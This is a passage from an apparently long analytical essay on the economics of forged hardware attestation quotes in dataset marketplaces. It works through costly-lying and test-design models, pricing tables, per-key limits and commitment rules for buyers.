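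Kartik's model gives the opposite answer for small k, because claims are capped and the same pressure to exaggerate makes sellers bunch at the highest claim. This matters for test design because, as Kartik notes, full separation becomes possible for large enough k if the best type's cheapest claim lies below the top of the scale. Suppose that no genuine dataset passes more than 80 percent of a test's checks, but that fake records can push the score as high as 100 percent, which leaves sellers some room to exaggerate. With b = 1 and k = 5, every type up to 0.80 can then separate. The buyer learns each dataset's quality exactly, though every seller above the worst still pays to fake records.

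Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani also showed that gullible receivers can take the place of lying costs. If the receiver takes claims literally with some probability, the sender limits her exaggeration to avoid pushing a gullible receiver past the action she wants. When types have no limit in either direction, a sender who faces a gullible receiver with probability 1/4 exaggerates by four times her bias. This seems unlikely to help a dataset buyer, because a seller who wants the highest possible price can never push a gullible buyer too far, so gullible buyers only give her more reason to lie.

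### How well the model fits attestation

The cap on claims in Kartik's model fits test scores, which usually have a maximum that a forger can't usefully exceed. If forging costs behave as Kartik assumes, buyers should expect a cluster of perfect scores and should pay less for them than a true perfect score would be worth.

They should also expect a gap in claims just below 1. At k = 4, nobody claims anything between 0.86 and 1. If a buyer does see a claim of 0.9, then under the test described above they should treat it as coming from the cutoff type and pay 0.62.

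That gap would probably disappear in a real market. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who each privately know which report costs them least. Sampling error in a test makes that report differ between senders, because two datasets of equal quality can get honest scores of 0.58 and 0.63. In the equilibria Bertomeu examines, where the receiver's response rises smoothly with the report, these differences fill in the gaps between claims, though senders can still crowd at the highest report.

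Kartik's assumptions about the cost of lying fit less well. He requires that each step away from the truth costs more than the last, and that each step up costs less for a better type. The ways of faking a score described earlier often violate at least one of these conditions.

| Way of lying | Does each further step cost more? | Is a step up cheaper for a better dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or faked measurement | No | No |
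| Random faults in the computation | Yes | No |
| Doctored records at a constant price | No | No |
| Doctored records, easiest first | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated tests | Yes, up to a limit | Yes |
| Penalties that grow faster than the lie | Yes, until the seller has nothing left to lose | Yes |

Random faults are unsuitable, even though higher scores take more runs, because a seller at 0.2 and a seller at 0.7 need the same hundred runs to reach 0.99. Doctored records at $2 each have a similar weakness. A seller with a worse dataset pays more in total, but the next hundred records cost $200 whether the seller has already faked none or five hundred, so going one step further is no cheaper for the seller with the better dataset.

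Repeated testing fits the model best, and the buyer can subtract the usual overstatement. But in the earlier example the lie could not exceed 0.05, so this case matters little.

Penalties are the most promising source of growing costs, and the size of k matters for them. In the earlier example, the expected penalties equal $1,000 times the square of the lie. If a perfect dataset sells for $10,000, those penalties are 0.1(x − t)² in units of t, so k is 0.1.

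A seller who cares only about money falls slightly outside Kartik's assumptions, because she values each extra dollar equally, but the same reasoning applies. If everyone claims 1, the buyer pays $5,000. The worst seller expects a penalty of $1,000 and keeps $4,000, whereas she would get nothing if she were honest. So everyone claims 1 and the buyer learns nothing. The penalty would have to be more than five times as large for the worst seller to prefer honesty.

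Few sellers can pay penalties that keep growing. A seller with a $500 deposit and no other assets that can be seized loses at most $500, whether she lies by 0.6 or by 1. Bertomeu describes work by Caskey, which finds that the pooling can occur among the low types when penalties have an upper limit. It's therefore risky to assume that Kartik's pattern holds when a seller can forfeit her deposit and owe nothing more.

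Kartik also assumes that the receiver knows k. A dataset buyer may not know whether the seller has a soldering iron, a rented key, or neither, and if he doesn't, he can't infer the true score from the reported one. A reported score of 0.84 implies a true score of 0.60 if every seller has k = 4, but close to 0.84 if k is very large.

Kartik's model fits the stolen key worst, because with a stolen key every lie has the same fixed cost c. In Kartik's model a tiny lie costs almost nothing, so nearly every type tells one. With a fixed cost, a seller gives up tiny lies first.

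## Disclosure when a stolen key supports any claim

Suppose a seller in the four-type example can forge any quote at a cost of 0.5. If nobody forged, the buyer would pay 0.8 for a quote of 0.8, and every 0.2 seller would want to forge one because she would keep 0.3 instead of 0.2. If they all did, those quotes would be worth only 0.5 on average, and the forgers would keep nothing. In equilibrium, one in five of the 0.2 sellers forges and a quote of 0.8 sells for 0.7, so a 0.2 seller ends up with 0.2 whether she forges or not. The 0.4 and 0.6 sellers tell the truth and receive full value. The 0.8 seller also tells the truth but loses 0.1 because of the forgers.

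### One forging cost for everyone

The same reasoning works when types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The following illustrative model is not from Kartik's paper. The buyer pays what he expects the dataset to be worth. A true quote is free, a false one costs c whatever it claims, and everybody knows c.

A forger can make any claim for the same cost c, so she picks one that sells for the highest price, V. Forgers therefore don't make claims of V or less, so those claims are true and sell at face value. Claims above V all sell for V, because if one of them had no forgers, it would be worth more than V and forgers would switch to it.

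Sellers with t below V − c forge, because forging gets them V − c and telling the truth gets them only t. Sellers with t between V − c and V tell the truth, and the buyer believes them. Sellers with t above V also tell the truth but receive only V.

The buyer is right on average, which determines V. Sellers above V receive less than their datasets are worth, by (1 − V)²/2 in total. Forgers receive more than theirs are worth. The excess ranges from V for the worst seller down to c for the last seller who forges, and adds up to (V² − c²)/2. The two amounts must be equal:

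(1 − V)² = V² − c²

This gives

V = (1 + c²)/2

and the share of sellers who forge, V − c, is (1 − c)²/2.

Without quotes, the buyer's average squared error is 1/12. Quotes reduce it by the fraction 4c³ − 3c⁴, which the table lists as "uncertainty removed".

| Forging cost c | Price of any claim above V | Sellers who forge | Uncertainty removed | Forging cost averaged over all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
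| 0.1 | 0.505 | 40.5% | 0.4% | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 32% | 3% | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 12.5% | 31% | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.005 |

The first row is the earlier case of a $1,000 attack and a perfect dataset that sells for $10,000. Quotes are nearly worthless in this case, even though forging one costs money. For quotes to remove half of the buyer's uncertainty, a forgery has to cost about 61 percent of the price of a perfect dataset.

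Forgery stops only at c = 1, the most the worst seller could gain by passing for the best, but it is already rare at c = 0.99, where one seller in 20,000 forges. If an attack costs $1,000 and the forger can use it only once, quotes are therefore reliable for datasets worth up to about $1,000. If she can sign a hundred quotes, the limit falls to about $10.

Total spending on forgery is c(1 − c)²/2, which peaks at c = 1/3. At that cost, 22 percent of sellers forge, spending averages 0.074 per seller, and quotes remove only 11 percent of the buyer's uncertainty. A marketplace that raised the cost of a forgery from $1,000 to $3,333 in the $10,000 example would nearly double the money that sellers waste on forging. Kartik's model has a similar peak at intermediate costs.

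Forgers spend most of what they take from the best sellers on forging. At c = 0.5, honest sellers above V lose 0.070, averaged over all sellers. Forgers spend 0.063 of this on their attacks and keep 0.008.

### Which quotes are forged

The buyer's agent needs only one rule: pay the claim or V, whichever is lower. The rule treats all claims above V alike, but they are not equally likely to be false. A genuine seller who claims x is worth x − V more than her price. The average forger is worth (V − c)/2, so she falls short of the price by V − (V − c)/2, or (V + c)/2. For claims of x to be worth V on average, there must be

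(x − V) / ((V + c)/2)

forged quotes for every genuine one. At c = 0.5, forgeries make up about 4 percent of quotes for 0.65, 24 percent of quotes for 0.8 and 40 percent of quotes for 1. A perfect score should make the buyer the most suspicious, yet he pays the same for it as for 0.65, because the genuine perfect datasets make up for the extra fakes.

People in experiments spread their lies in a roughly similar way. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, gave participants a random number and paid them according to the number they reported. The most common lie was the maximum, but some liars claimed less, and more of them did so when the experimenter couldn't see the true number. Those participants may have wanted to look honest. The forgers in the model instead spread out because, if they all claimed 1, the buyer would pay less for a claim of 1 than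 for a claim of 0.9.

### Who lies

Nearly everyone exaggerates in Kartik's model, but with a fixed cost only the worst sellers lie. A seller in the middle loses nothing by being honest, because the buyer doesn't discount her claim.

| Sellers | Cost grows with the lie (Kartik) | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Exaggerate, but the buyer can work out their quality | Forge a claim above V |
| Middle | Exaggerate more, and the buyer can still work out their quality | Tell the truth and receive full value |
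| Best | Claim 1 and receive the average value of their group | Tell the truth and receive V, along with the forgers |
| Smallest lie anyone tells | Close to zero | Larger than c |

The buyer's risks also differ between the two models. In Kartik's model with k = 4, a dataset with a claim of 1 is worth at least 0.62, so the buyer can't overpay by much. If every forgery costs 0.5, he pays 0.625 for each dataset with a claim above V, and a quarter of them are worth less than 0.125. He is also more likely to misjudge honest sellers if he assumes the wrong model. Kartik's discount would lead him to pay 0.20 for a claim of 0.40, but that claim is true when every forgery costs the same.

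Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, draw the same contrast between lies that disguise a sender as somebody else and lies that merely inflate the language. They describe a model by Dziuda and Salas in which lying is free but the receiver catches each lie with some probability. As in the fixed-cost model, the lowest types claim to be among the highest and everyone else is honest. The receiver can't tell the liars he misses from the honest senders at the top.

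This case is relevant to a marketplace that can detect some forgeries but can't fine anyone. A seller caught lying still receives the average value of a liar's dataset. Suppose dataset values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the buyer catches a lie with probability p. A dataset that is claimed to have the top value and passes the check then sells for (2 − p)/(4 − 3p). When the buyer catches half of all lies, this price is 0.60 and 40 percent of sellers lie. When he catches 90 percent of lies, 15 percent of sellers still lie, because a seller with a nearly worthless dataset has little to lose.

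Sadakane and Tam go further and let the receiver decide whether to pay for an inspection. In the best outcome for the receiver, the highest types make precise claims, the lowest types imitate them, and the receiver inspects some of those claims at random. Types in the middle make a vague claim that he never inspects. The information he gets from inspections is worth exactly what he pays for them, so his whole gain comes from the senders whom the threat of inspection keeps honest.

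### When only some sellers can forge

Forging costs probably differ between sellers. A seller who already has a stolen key can forge for almost nothing, while one with no technical skills or contacts may be unable to forge at any price. Suppose a share φ of sellers can forge for free and the rest can't forge at all. Suppose also that whether a seller can forge is independent of the quality of her dataset.

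Again, claims above some V all sell for V. Every able seller with a dataset worth less than V now forges, so the forgers receive φV²/2 more than their datasets are worth. Setting this equal to the loss of the sellers above V gives

(1 − V)² = φV²

and so

V = 1 / (1 + √φ)

| Sellers who can forge (φ) | Price of any claim above V | Share of those claims that are forged | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
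| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 9% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 24% | 77% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 31% |

If one seller in a hundred can forge, the best claim loses 9 percent of its value, and honest sellers with excellent datasets bear the loss. The loss is this large because forgers concentrate on the top claims, which few genuine sellers make. The buyer can still believe every claim below 0.91, so he learns most of what he wants to know.

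The square root also appeared in the earlier case where some sellers have no evidence. When one seller in a hundred had none, the price a silent seller gets rose from 0 to 0.09. One forger in a hundred lowers the price of a perfect quote by the same amount.

### What news of an attack does to honest quotes

When researchers publish a new attack, more sellers can forge attestations, and buyers know it. Suppose φ rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. An honest seller with a perfect $10,000 dataset could get about $9,100 before the news and $7,600 after it, even though her dataset and machine are the same. The loss is larger when others can easily copy the attack. Published board designs and attack code raise φ more than a bare announcement does. The SGAxe team's Twitter bot, which signed quotes for anyone who asked, would have pushed φ close to 1 for any buyer who still accepted its keys.

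Buyers set prices by their estimate of φ, so a rumor of an attack can hurt honest sellers as much as an actual attack. An attack that stays secret hurts buyers instead. Suppose φ has risen to 10 percent but buyers still think it is 1 percent and pay 0.91 for the top claims. Half of the top claims are then forged, and the datasets sold under them are worth 0.70 on average, so buyers overpay by about $2,000 per dataset. Disclosing the attack ends these losses but moves part of the cost to honest sellers.

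A patch lowers φ if buyers also refuse quotes from unpatched machines. No patch can stop interposers, so buyers can lower φ for those attacks only by accepting quotes from fewer places, such as data centers that a forger can't easily enter.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a similar loss of credibility for political recordings. As synthetic recordings become more common, a genuine unsigned one becomes harder to believe, even if it passes a detector. In one case, 30 percent of recordings are synthetic and 90 percent of genuine ones carry a signed record of their origin. An unsigned recording that passes the better of two detectors then has only a 69 percent chance of being genuine, partly because most genuine recordings are signed. The model assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. If somebody stole a signing key, signed recordings would lose credibility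 too, as quotes do here.

### Higher stakes

The two models are special cases of one equation. If a share φ of sellers can forge at a cost of c and the others can't forge at all,

(1 − V)² = φ(V² − c²)

Setting φ to 1 gives the first model, and setting c to 0 gives the second. Bertomeu and colleagues unified two models of silence in a similar way. They estimated disclosure costs from managers' earnings forecasts and found that these costs were high on average and varied widely. Forging costs probably vary at least as much.

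Sellers who forge for free can lower the price of the top claims even if the average forging cost stays the same. If every seller's forging cost is 0.5, the top claims sell for 0.625. If half of sellers forge for free and the other half would have to pay 1, the average is still 0.5, but the price falls to 0.59.

When datasets become more valuable, c falls because the attack's dollar cost stays the same. The next table assumes a $1,000 attack that each forger can use once.

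| Price of a perfect dataset | c | Price of claims above V if 10% of sellers can forge | If everyone can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $1,250 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.505 |

Most of the fall in the price of top claims occurs as dataset values rise from $1,000 to $2,000. Above $2,000, many more sellers start forging, but each lowers the price less because their datasets are worth closer to it. If only a tenth of sellers can forge, the price never falls below 0.76, however valuable datasets become. A marketplace for expensive data therefore gains more from limiting who can forge than from making each forgery somewhat more expensive.

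Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this problem more generally. Each person in their model has a natural action, what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can raise her action above that level. Her observed action depends on both. When stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. They apply this to credit scores, school tests and web searches. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, similarly find that data in general become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly.

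In the dataset market, the natural action is the score that an honest test would give, and the gaming ability is access to a stolen key. Suppose a tenth of sellers can forge. If a perfect dataset sells for $1,000 or less, nobody forges, and a high score gives no information about whether the seller could have. At $10,000, about 30 percent of the sellers who show a claim above V have access to a forgery, so the quote is partly a sign of that access.

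*Muddled Information* also finds that showing the same action to more observers can make it less informative for those already watching. A dataset seller can sell copies to several buyers, and a stolen key lets her sign a fresh quote for each one with that buyer's nonce. If everyone can forge at c = 0.5 for one sale, selling to five buyers cuts the cost per sale to 0.1, and the share of the first buyer's uncertainty that quotes remove falls from 31 percent to 0.4 percent.

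Some of the evidence on higher stakes is encouraging. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either to hold their schools accountable or to get into the country's top universities. When admission was at stake, the gap between rich and poor students widened, which suggests that wealthier students had prepared for the test. But the scores also predicted college outcomes better than when the test was used to hold schools accountable.

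This finding probably doesn't carry over to forged quotes. Preparing for a test may teach students something they will use in college, or the students who prepare may be the ones who would do well there anyway. A stolen key doesn't improve a dataset, and there is no obvious reason why sellers who have one would have better data.

### Forgery and silence

So far every seller has been able to show a true quote for free. In practice some have no working TEE, which gives them an excuse for silence. *Biased Voluntary Disclosure* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2010), an accounting paper, combines such an excuse with costly lying. It models a manager who may or may not have private news about her company. If she has some, she can stay silent or publish a report at a fixed cost. Exaggerating in the report adds a cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration, as in Kartik's example.

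Einhorn and Ziv found that the option to exaggerate doesn't change who stays silent. Among managers who publish, the one with the worst news has nobody below her to separate herself from, so she reports truthfully. Her choice between publishing and silence is therefore the same as if lying were impossible. Managers with better news exaggerate more, up to a limit, and investors can work out the truth from every report. Einhorn and Ziv predict that making misreporting harder or easier won't affect managers' willingness to disclose, unless lying is free. In that case reports mean nothing, and every manager stays silent to save the cost of publishing.

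Their result depends on the assumption that a manager without news can't publish a report at all. As they put it, she can falsify information but not manufacture it, just as a company can distort the results of a laboratory test but can't invent a test that never took place. A stolen attestation key breaks this assumption because it lets a seller who has no TEE and has run no test sign a quote for 0.9.

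Adding such sellers to the fixed-cost model gives mixed results. Suppose a tenth of sellers have no genuine quote, and anyone can forge one for c. Without forgery, the buyer pays a silent seller 0.24, as calculated earlier. Forging is profitable only if V − c exceeds 0.24, so nobody forges once c reaches 0.76, compared with 1 when silent sellers received nothing.

For c between about 0.30 and 0.76, the top claims sell for 0.24 + c, so a seller who would otherwise be silent does equally well by forging. In the simplest outcome, all such sellers are equally likely to forge, and silence is still worth 0.24. Each forger's dataset is then worth c less than its price on average, and 90 percent of sellers have genuine quotes, so the share who forge is

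0.9(1 − V)² / (2c)

At c = 0.5, V is 0.74 and about 6 percent of sellers forge, compared with 12.5 percent when every seller had a genuine quote. Einhorn and Ziv's conclusion still holds over this range because forgery doesn't change the price a silent seller receives. It fails when c is below 0.30, because every seller who would have been silent forges instead, including those who have nothing to show.

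Buyers can benefit when some sellers have an excuse for silence. At c = 0.5, quotes and silence together remove about 52 percent of the buyer's uncertainty when a tenth of sellers have no genuine quote, but only 31 percent when every seller has one. The excuse lets sellers with poor datasets pass, at no cost, as sellers who have no genuine quote, so fewer of them forge quotes to look like the best sellers. This weakens the earlier case for admitting only sellers with working TEEs. That rule helps when nobody can forge, but at a moderate forging cost it can lead sellers with poor datasets to forge quotes instead of staying silent.

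### When a small cost of forging is enough

A low forging cost helps the buyer little in these models because every seller wants the highest price. A small cost can matter much more when the sender has almost no stake in what the receiver decides. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) gives the example of a broker who advises an investor and earns a fee on every trade, whether the investor buys or sells.

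Suppose the broker earns the same fee whether the investor buys or sells. He then has no reason to lie about which is better, so his advice could be informative even if lying carries no penalty. But if he slightly prefers one trade for private reasons unrelated to the investor's interests, he will recommend that trade whatever he knows. Barton proves that such private preferences generally destroy communication when the sender's preferences are otherwise independent of the truth.

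A small cost of lying can restore disclosure, depending on what the sender can claim. If each message names one exact state of the world and all lies in a given state cost the same, only two simple patterns of communication remain possible. In one, only one message is ever a lie, and in the other, the sender lies in only one state.

In Barton's model of "weakly verified disclosure", the sender shows pieces of evidence, each of which rules out one possible state, and can fabricate any piece at a low cost. Barton suggests that this describes an unreliable verification process that rarely catches lies. A far wider range of communication survives in this model because the sender can be vague. He can match each message to a true statement about which states he has ruled out, so lying always costs slightly more than honesty.

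A similar case for attestation would be a seller who offers two AI models at the same price and uses quotes to show which one suits the buyer's task. She earns the same from either sale, so forging a quote would cost her more than she could gain, even if the cost were small. The dataset seller, by contrast, always gets a higher price for a better quote. If her forging cost is 0.1, her quotes still remove less than half a percent of the buyer's uncertainty.

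## Rules a receiver can set in advance when evidence can be faked

So far the buyer has judged each quote as it arrived, and sellers have forged in response. The buyer can do better by announcing a rule in advance that makes forging unprofitable, and then keeping to it.

### How much can depend on a quote

Consider a marketplace that decides whether to list a dataset, where a listing is worth G to the seller. The marketplace lists her with probability x if she shows a valid quote that her dataset meets its standard, and with probability y if she shows none. A forged quote raises her chance by x − y and costs her c, so forging does not pay when

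(x − y)G ≤ c

with both G and c in dollars. If a listing is worth $1,000 and a forgery costs only the $159 in parts for DDRop, the gap between x and y can be at most 0.159. The marketplace could list everyone with a quote and 84.1 percent of those without one. It could also list 15.9 percent of those with a quote and nobody else.

The better choice depends on what the marketplace would do without evidence. Suppose half of all datasets are good, and every seller of a good dataset has a genuine quote. Listing a good dataset earns the marketplace $100 and listing a bad one costs it $200, so without evidence it lists nothing. If it lists 15.9 percent of sellers with quotes, it earns $7.95 per applicant, compared with $50 if nobody could forge quotes. If a good listing instead earned $200 and a bad one cost $100, the marketplace would list everyone without evidence, and should turn away only 15.9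 percent of sellers without quotes. This again adds $7.95 per applicant out of a possible $50. In both cases, a forgeable quote is worth c/G times as much as an unforgeable one.

This is still more than the marketplace gets by judging each quote as it arrives. In the first case, half of the sellers with bad datasets would then forge, and the losses from their listings would cancel the earnings from listings of good datasets.

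A penalty widens the permitted gap. If a forger also loses a $1,000 deposit 30 percent of the time, her expected cost rises by $300 and the gap can be as large as 0.459.

The same reasoning applies to prices. If forging costs every seller c, in units of t, the highest and lowest prices can differ by at most c. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1, the most accurate rule pays a dataset its true quality if that is between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2, the lower limit if it is worse, and the upper limit if it is better. Nobody forges, because a forger would keep at most (1 + c)/2 − c, which equals the lower limit that every seller is guaranteed. Compared with paying 0.5 for everything, the rule reduces the average squared error in prices by the fraction 1 − (1 − c)³.

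| Forging cost c | Prices under the rule | Pricing error removed by the rule | Pricing error removed without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 49% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 88% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 99.9% | 95% |

At c = 0.1, however, the buyer pays 0.45 for a worthless dataset. Anyone can produce worthless datasets, so such a rule works only for a fixed group of sellers. If anyone can enter, the lowest price has to be close to zero, and the highest can then be no more than about c.

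### Limits per key

The inequality assumes that the seller pays c for each forgery, but a stolen key can sign many quotes. If she uses it for n listings, forging yields no profit only when n(x − y)G ≤ c. For a hundred listings worth $1,000 each, the largest permitted gap between x and y falls from 0.159 to 0.00159. A marketplace that applied the 0.159 limit to each listing separately would let a forger gain $15,900 from an attack that cost $159.

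The limit must therefore apply to the total value that depends on one key. If listings are worth $10 each, the marketplace can rely fully on 15 quotes from the same machine, covering $150 of listings, before it must ask for other evidence. It can count the quotes from each machine because the certificates in Intel's current scheme identify the machine.

A thief can get around a poorly designed count in several ways. If each marketplace keeps its own count, she can use up the limit at one and move to the next, so marketplaces have to share their counts. If the limit resets every month, she can earn $1,908 a year (12 × $159) from a key that nobody revokes. If she has stolen one of Intel's intermediate keys, she can invent a new machine for every quote, and only a limit on everything certified under that key would stop her.

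She can also move her interposer to another machine. Compromising the second machine requires no new parts, so she pays only for some labor and whatever she loses when she resells the machine. A limit per machine should therefore be no higher than the cost of compromising one more machine, which may be well below the cost of the first. Otherwise, the marketplace has to find out who owns each machine and set a limit per owner.

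These limits also affect honest sellers. Fifty tenants of one cloud server could reach its limit in a day without forging anything. Location checks help because the marketplace can set a higher limit for the key of a server in a guarded data center.

### Setting the standard too high on purpose

Doctored records, unlike a stolen key, cost more for a bigger lie, and a receiver can use this to screen out bad datasets.

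In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test when an agent can secretly falsify what goes into it. Their main example is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions only during the regulator's tests. The agent wants approval whatever the truth, while the receiver wants to approve only cases that truly meet a standard. A designer on the receiver's side publishes the test, which may recommend approval at random. The agent then decides whether to falsify, and the receiver sees the result and decides whether to approve. The cost of falsifying grows with the size of the change, but one large change never costs more than reaching the same point in two smaller ones.

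The earlier test of 1,000 records illustrates their result. Each fake costs $2, so raising the score by 0.1 costs $200. Types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the buyer gains t − 0.6 from approving a dataset of type t, so he wants only those above 0.6. Approval is worth $500 to the seller. If the buyer sets the pass mark at 0.6, sellers between 0.35 and 0.6 can profitably fake enough records to pass. If he raises it to 0.85, a seller at 0.6 can just afford the 250 fakes she needs, and anyone lower would have to spend more than approval is worth. Sellers between 0.6 and 0.85 fake the difference, so the test passes exactly the datasets the buyer wants.

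Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test must induce it. If the test instead passed everyone who truthfully scored 0.6, sellers just below 0.6 would fake that score and pass too.

As approval becomes more valuable, the required pass mark eventually exceeds the highest possible score, which is 1. When approval is worth $1,000, the pass mark would have to be 1.1. Even with a pass mark of 1, a seller at 0.55 could buy a perfect score for $900 and gain $100. The best test deters her by approving an honest score of 0.55 with a probability of 10 percent, which is also worth $100 to her. The test therefore has to approve some datasets below the true standard.

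At still higher stakes, the test would have to give such chances to very poor datasets. Above $1,600, it is better to approve a perfect score only some of the time, which makes it less valuable.

| Value of approval | Pass mark | Chance of approval at the pass mark | Chance for an honest 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.85 | 100% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| $4,000 | 1 | 40% | 17.5% |

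When approval is worth $800, the test makes no mistakes, but good sellers pay for this accuracy. Those above 0.6 spend half of what approval is worth to them on faking records. Making fakes more expensive never hurts the receiver, but over a middle range it hurts the agents.

The method suits emissions tests better than datasets. A carmaker can cheat on the test without changing the car, but a dataset seller has to deliver the data she tested, including any fakes, or it won't match the fingerprint in the quote. Raising the pass mark also fails if the forger has a stolen key, because she can sign a perfect score as easily as any other.

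### When the receiver can see the faking

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver who can observe how much an agent falsifies, but not which cases are false. The test can then be designed so that falsification makes the results less valuable.

For example, a seller might have 100 datasets, 30 good and 70 bad. The buyer gains 1 from each good dataset he approves and loses 1 from each bad one. The test gives 20 of the good datasets a top mark and 10 a middle mark. It gives 10 of the bad ones a middle mark and 60 a bottom mark. The buyer breaks even on the datasets with a middle mark and approves them along with the top ones, so the seller makes 40 sales.

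If she disguises 30 bad datasets as good ones at no cost, 20 of them get a top mark, but the buyer sees the faking and stops approving middle marks. She still makes 40 sales, so she gains nothing by faking. The buyer earns 20 when she is honest, two thirds of the 30 he would earn if faking were impossible. If the buyer could not detect faking, free faking would make the test useless.

A test with many more grades does better still. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, with two types, the best such test secures at least half of the full-information payoff, whatever the stakes and however little faking costs. They assume perfect detection. They expect imperfect detection to help too, but do not prove it. Audits might reveal how many records a seller tends to doctor, but it is harder to see how a buyer would observe the use of a stolen key.

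### A fixed cost when the receiver can charge money

Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, study a lie that costs the same amount C whatever its size. The sender is a customer who wants to understate how much she values a monopolist's product, and the monopolist wants to know her true valuation. In an attestation version, a data vendor would set prices based on the needs that a customer's software attests, and the customer could forge the attestation.

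In the standard theory, where lying is free, the vendor worries about small lies, because each customer is tempted to pass for someone slightly less keen. With a fixed cost, small lies stop being worthwhile. In one of Severinov and Tam's examples, a customer with valuation θ gets θq − q²/2 from q units, and θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose the vendor believed everyone, sold each customer the efficient quantity, θ, and charged her its full value, θ²/2. The keenest customer, at θ = 1, would gain θ′(1 − θ′) by posing as θ′:

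| Valuation she claims | Gain before paying C |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The most tempting lie is a claim in the middle of the range, because claiming 0.95 barely lowers her bill and claiming 0.05 leaves her with almost none of the product. If C is at least 0.25, nobody lies and the vendor collects the full value from everyone.

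For a smaller C, the vendor has to change only some of its terms. At C = 0.15, only customers above 0.90 are tempted to lie, by posing as someone between 0.23 and 0.74. The vendor sells less than the efficient quantity to customers in that middle range and leaves those above 0.90 some of their gains. Everyone else gets the efficient quantity. If C were zero, the vendor would sell nothing to customers below 0.5 and too little to everyone else except the keenest. With any positive C, it serves all customers who value the product, because nobody would incur C to pose as someone who buys almost nothing.

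Nobody lies under the best contract, because the vendor can adjust what each customer pays. A marketplace that only approves or rejects has no payment to adjust, so the raised pass mark works by making good sellers fake their evidence.

### Later work on approval

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) return to approval without payments in a preliminary paper, *Score-based mechanisms*. When each step of faking costs the same, they find the rule described above. When each step costs more than the last, some agents below the true standard also fake. In their example, quality is spread evenly from −2 to 1 and the true standard is 0. If faking costs little, the best rule has everyone above −1/3 submit the top score and gives them all the same chance of approval. Agents between −1 and −1/3 exaggerate less and have a lower chance of approval.

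Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, add competition for a limited number of places. Their planner wants to choose the best applicants but also to limit what they waste on inflating their scores, which is proportional to the inflation. If the number of places grows with the number of applicants, as in college admissions, the planner should draw lots among applicants near the cutoff. With a strict cutoff, a slightly higher score can win a place, so applicants near the cutoff inflate their scores. A lottery removes that incentive and also reduces how far stronger applicants have to inflate their scores to stay ahead. Li and Qiu find that, within any range of applicants, the planner does best either by removing the incentive to inflate completely or by choosing strictly by score.

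A lottery near the cutoff would do little against a forger with stolen keys, who would skip that range and claim a top score. When forging has a fixed cost, the receiver has to limit the difference between the best and worst treatment, as in the deterrence inequality.

### Keeping to the rule

Many of these rules require the receiver to act against what he has learned. If the marketplace lists only 15.9 percent of sellers with quotes, nobody forges, so it knows that the other 84.1 percent are good too. It would then prefer to list them all, but if sellers expect it to do that, forging becomes worthwhile again.

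Frankel and Kartik give an example in which a designer who keeps updating a decision rule ends up putting a weight of 0.7 on a score that people can manipulate. The best fixed rule might have a weight of 0.6. People would then manipulate less, and the resulting data would justify a weight of 0.75, but the designer has to ignore that evidence and keep the weight at 0.6. Cutting the weight slightly from 0.7 makes decisions only slightly worse for given data, and the benefit from better data is larger than that loss.

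Competition makes such restraint difficult. A bank that gives credit scores less weight than their accuracy justifies loses good borrowers to its rivals. Under the price rule with c = 0.1, a rival could offer 0.7 for datasets with a genuine quote of 0.9, leaving the first buyer to pay 0.45 for worthless ones. The rule therefore needs a single large buyer or a marketplace that sets prices for everyone.

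Courts would help enforce only some of the rules. If a marketplace promises sellers without a quote an 84.1 percent chance of a listing and then lists none of them, those sellers can complain. But if it lists a good dataset that its rule required it to reject, both it and the seller gain, so neither has a reason to complain. Rules that are too generous are therefore probably easier to enforce than rules that are too strict.

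The temptation is greater when testing takes place over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses how intensively to test him. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost per unit of time. The employer deters imitation only if the rate of passes times the gain from passing, plus the rate of failures times the loss from failing, does not exceed that cost. This is the same deterrence inequality, applied at every moment. An employer who could commit to a rule would keep the test constant throughout, even when she was almost sure whether the worker was good, but one who can't commit will stop testing once she would rather hire or fire.

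When nobody can fake the evidence, the receiver often gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) draws on a 2017 result by Hart, Kremer and Perry, under which the receiver can do as well in equilibrium as with the best such rule. In *The (No) Value of Commitment*, Hancart (2025) notes that most results on commitment with hard evidence come from models where the receiver doesn't care which best response the sender chooses. He also constructs a case with hard evidence where commitment helps. Forgery changes the value of commitment in the marketplace example, where the quote was worth $7.95 per applicant with a rule and nothing without one.

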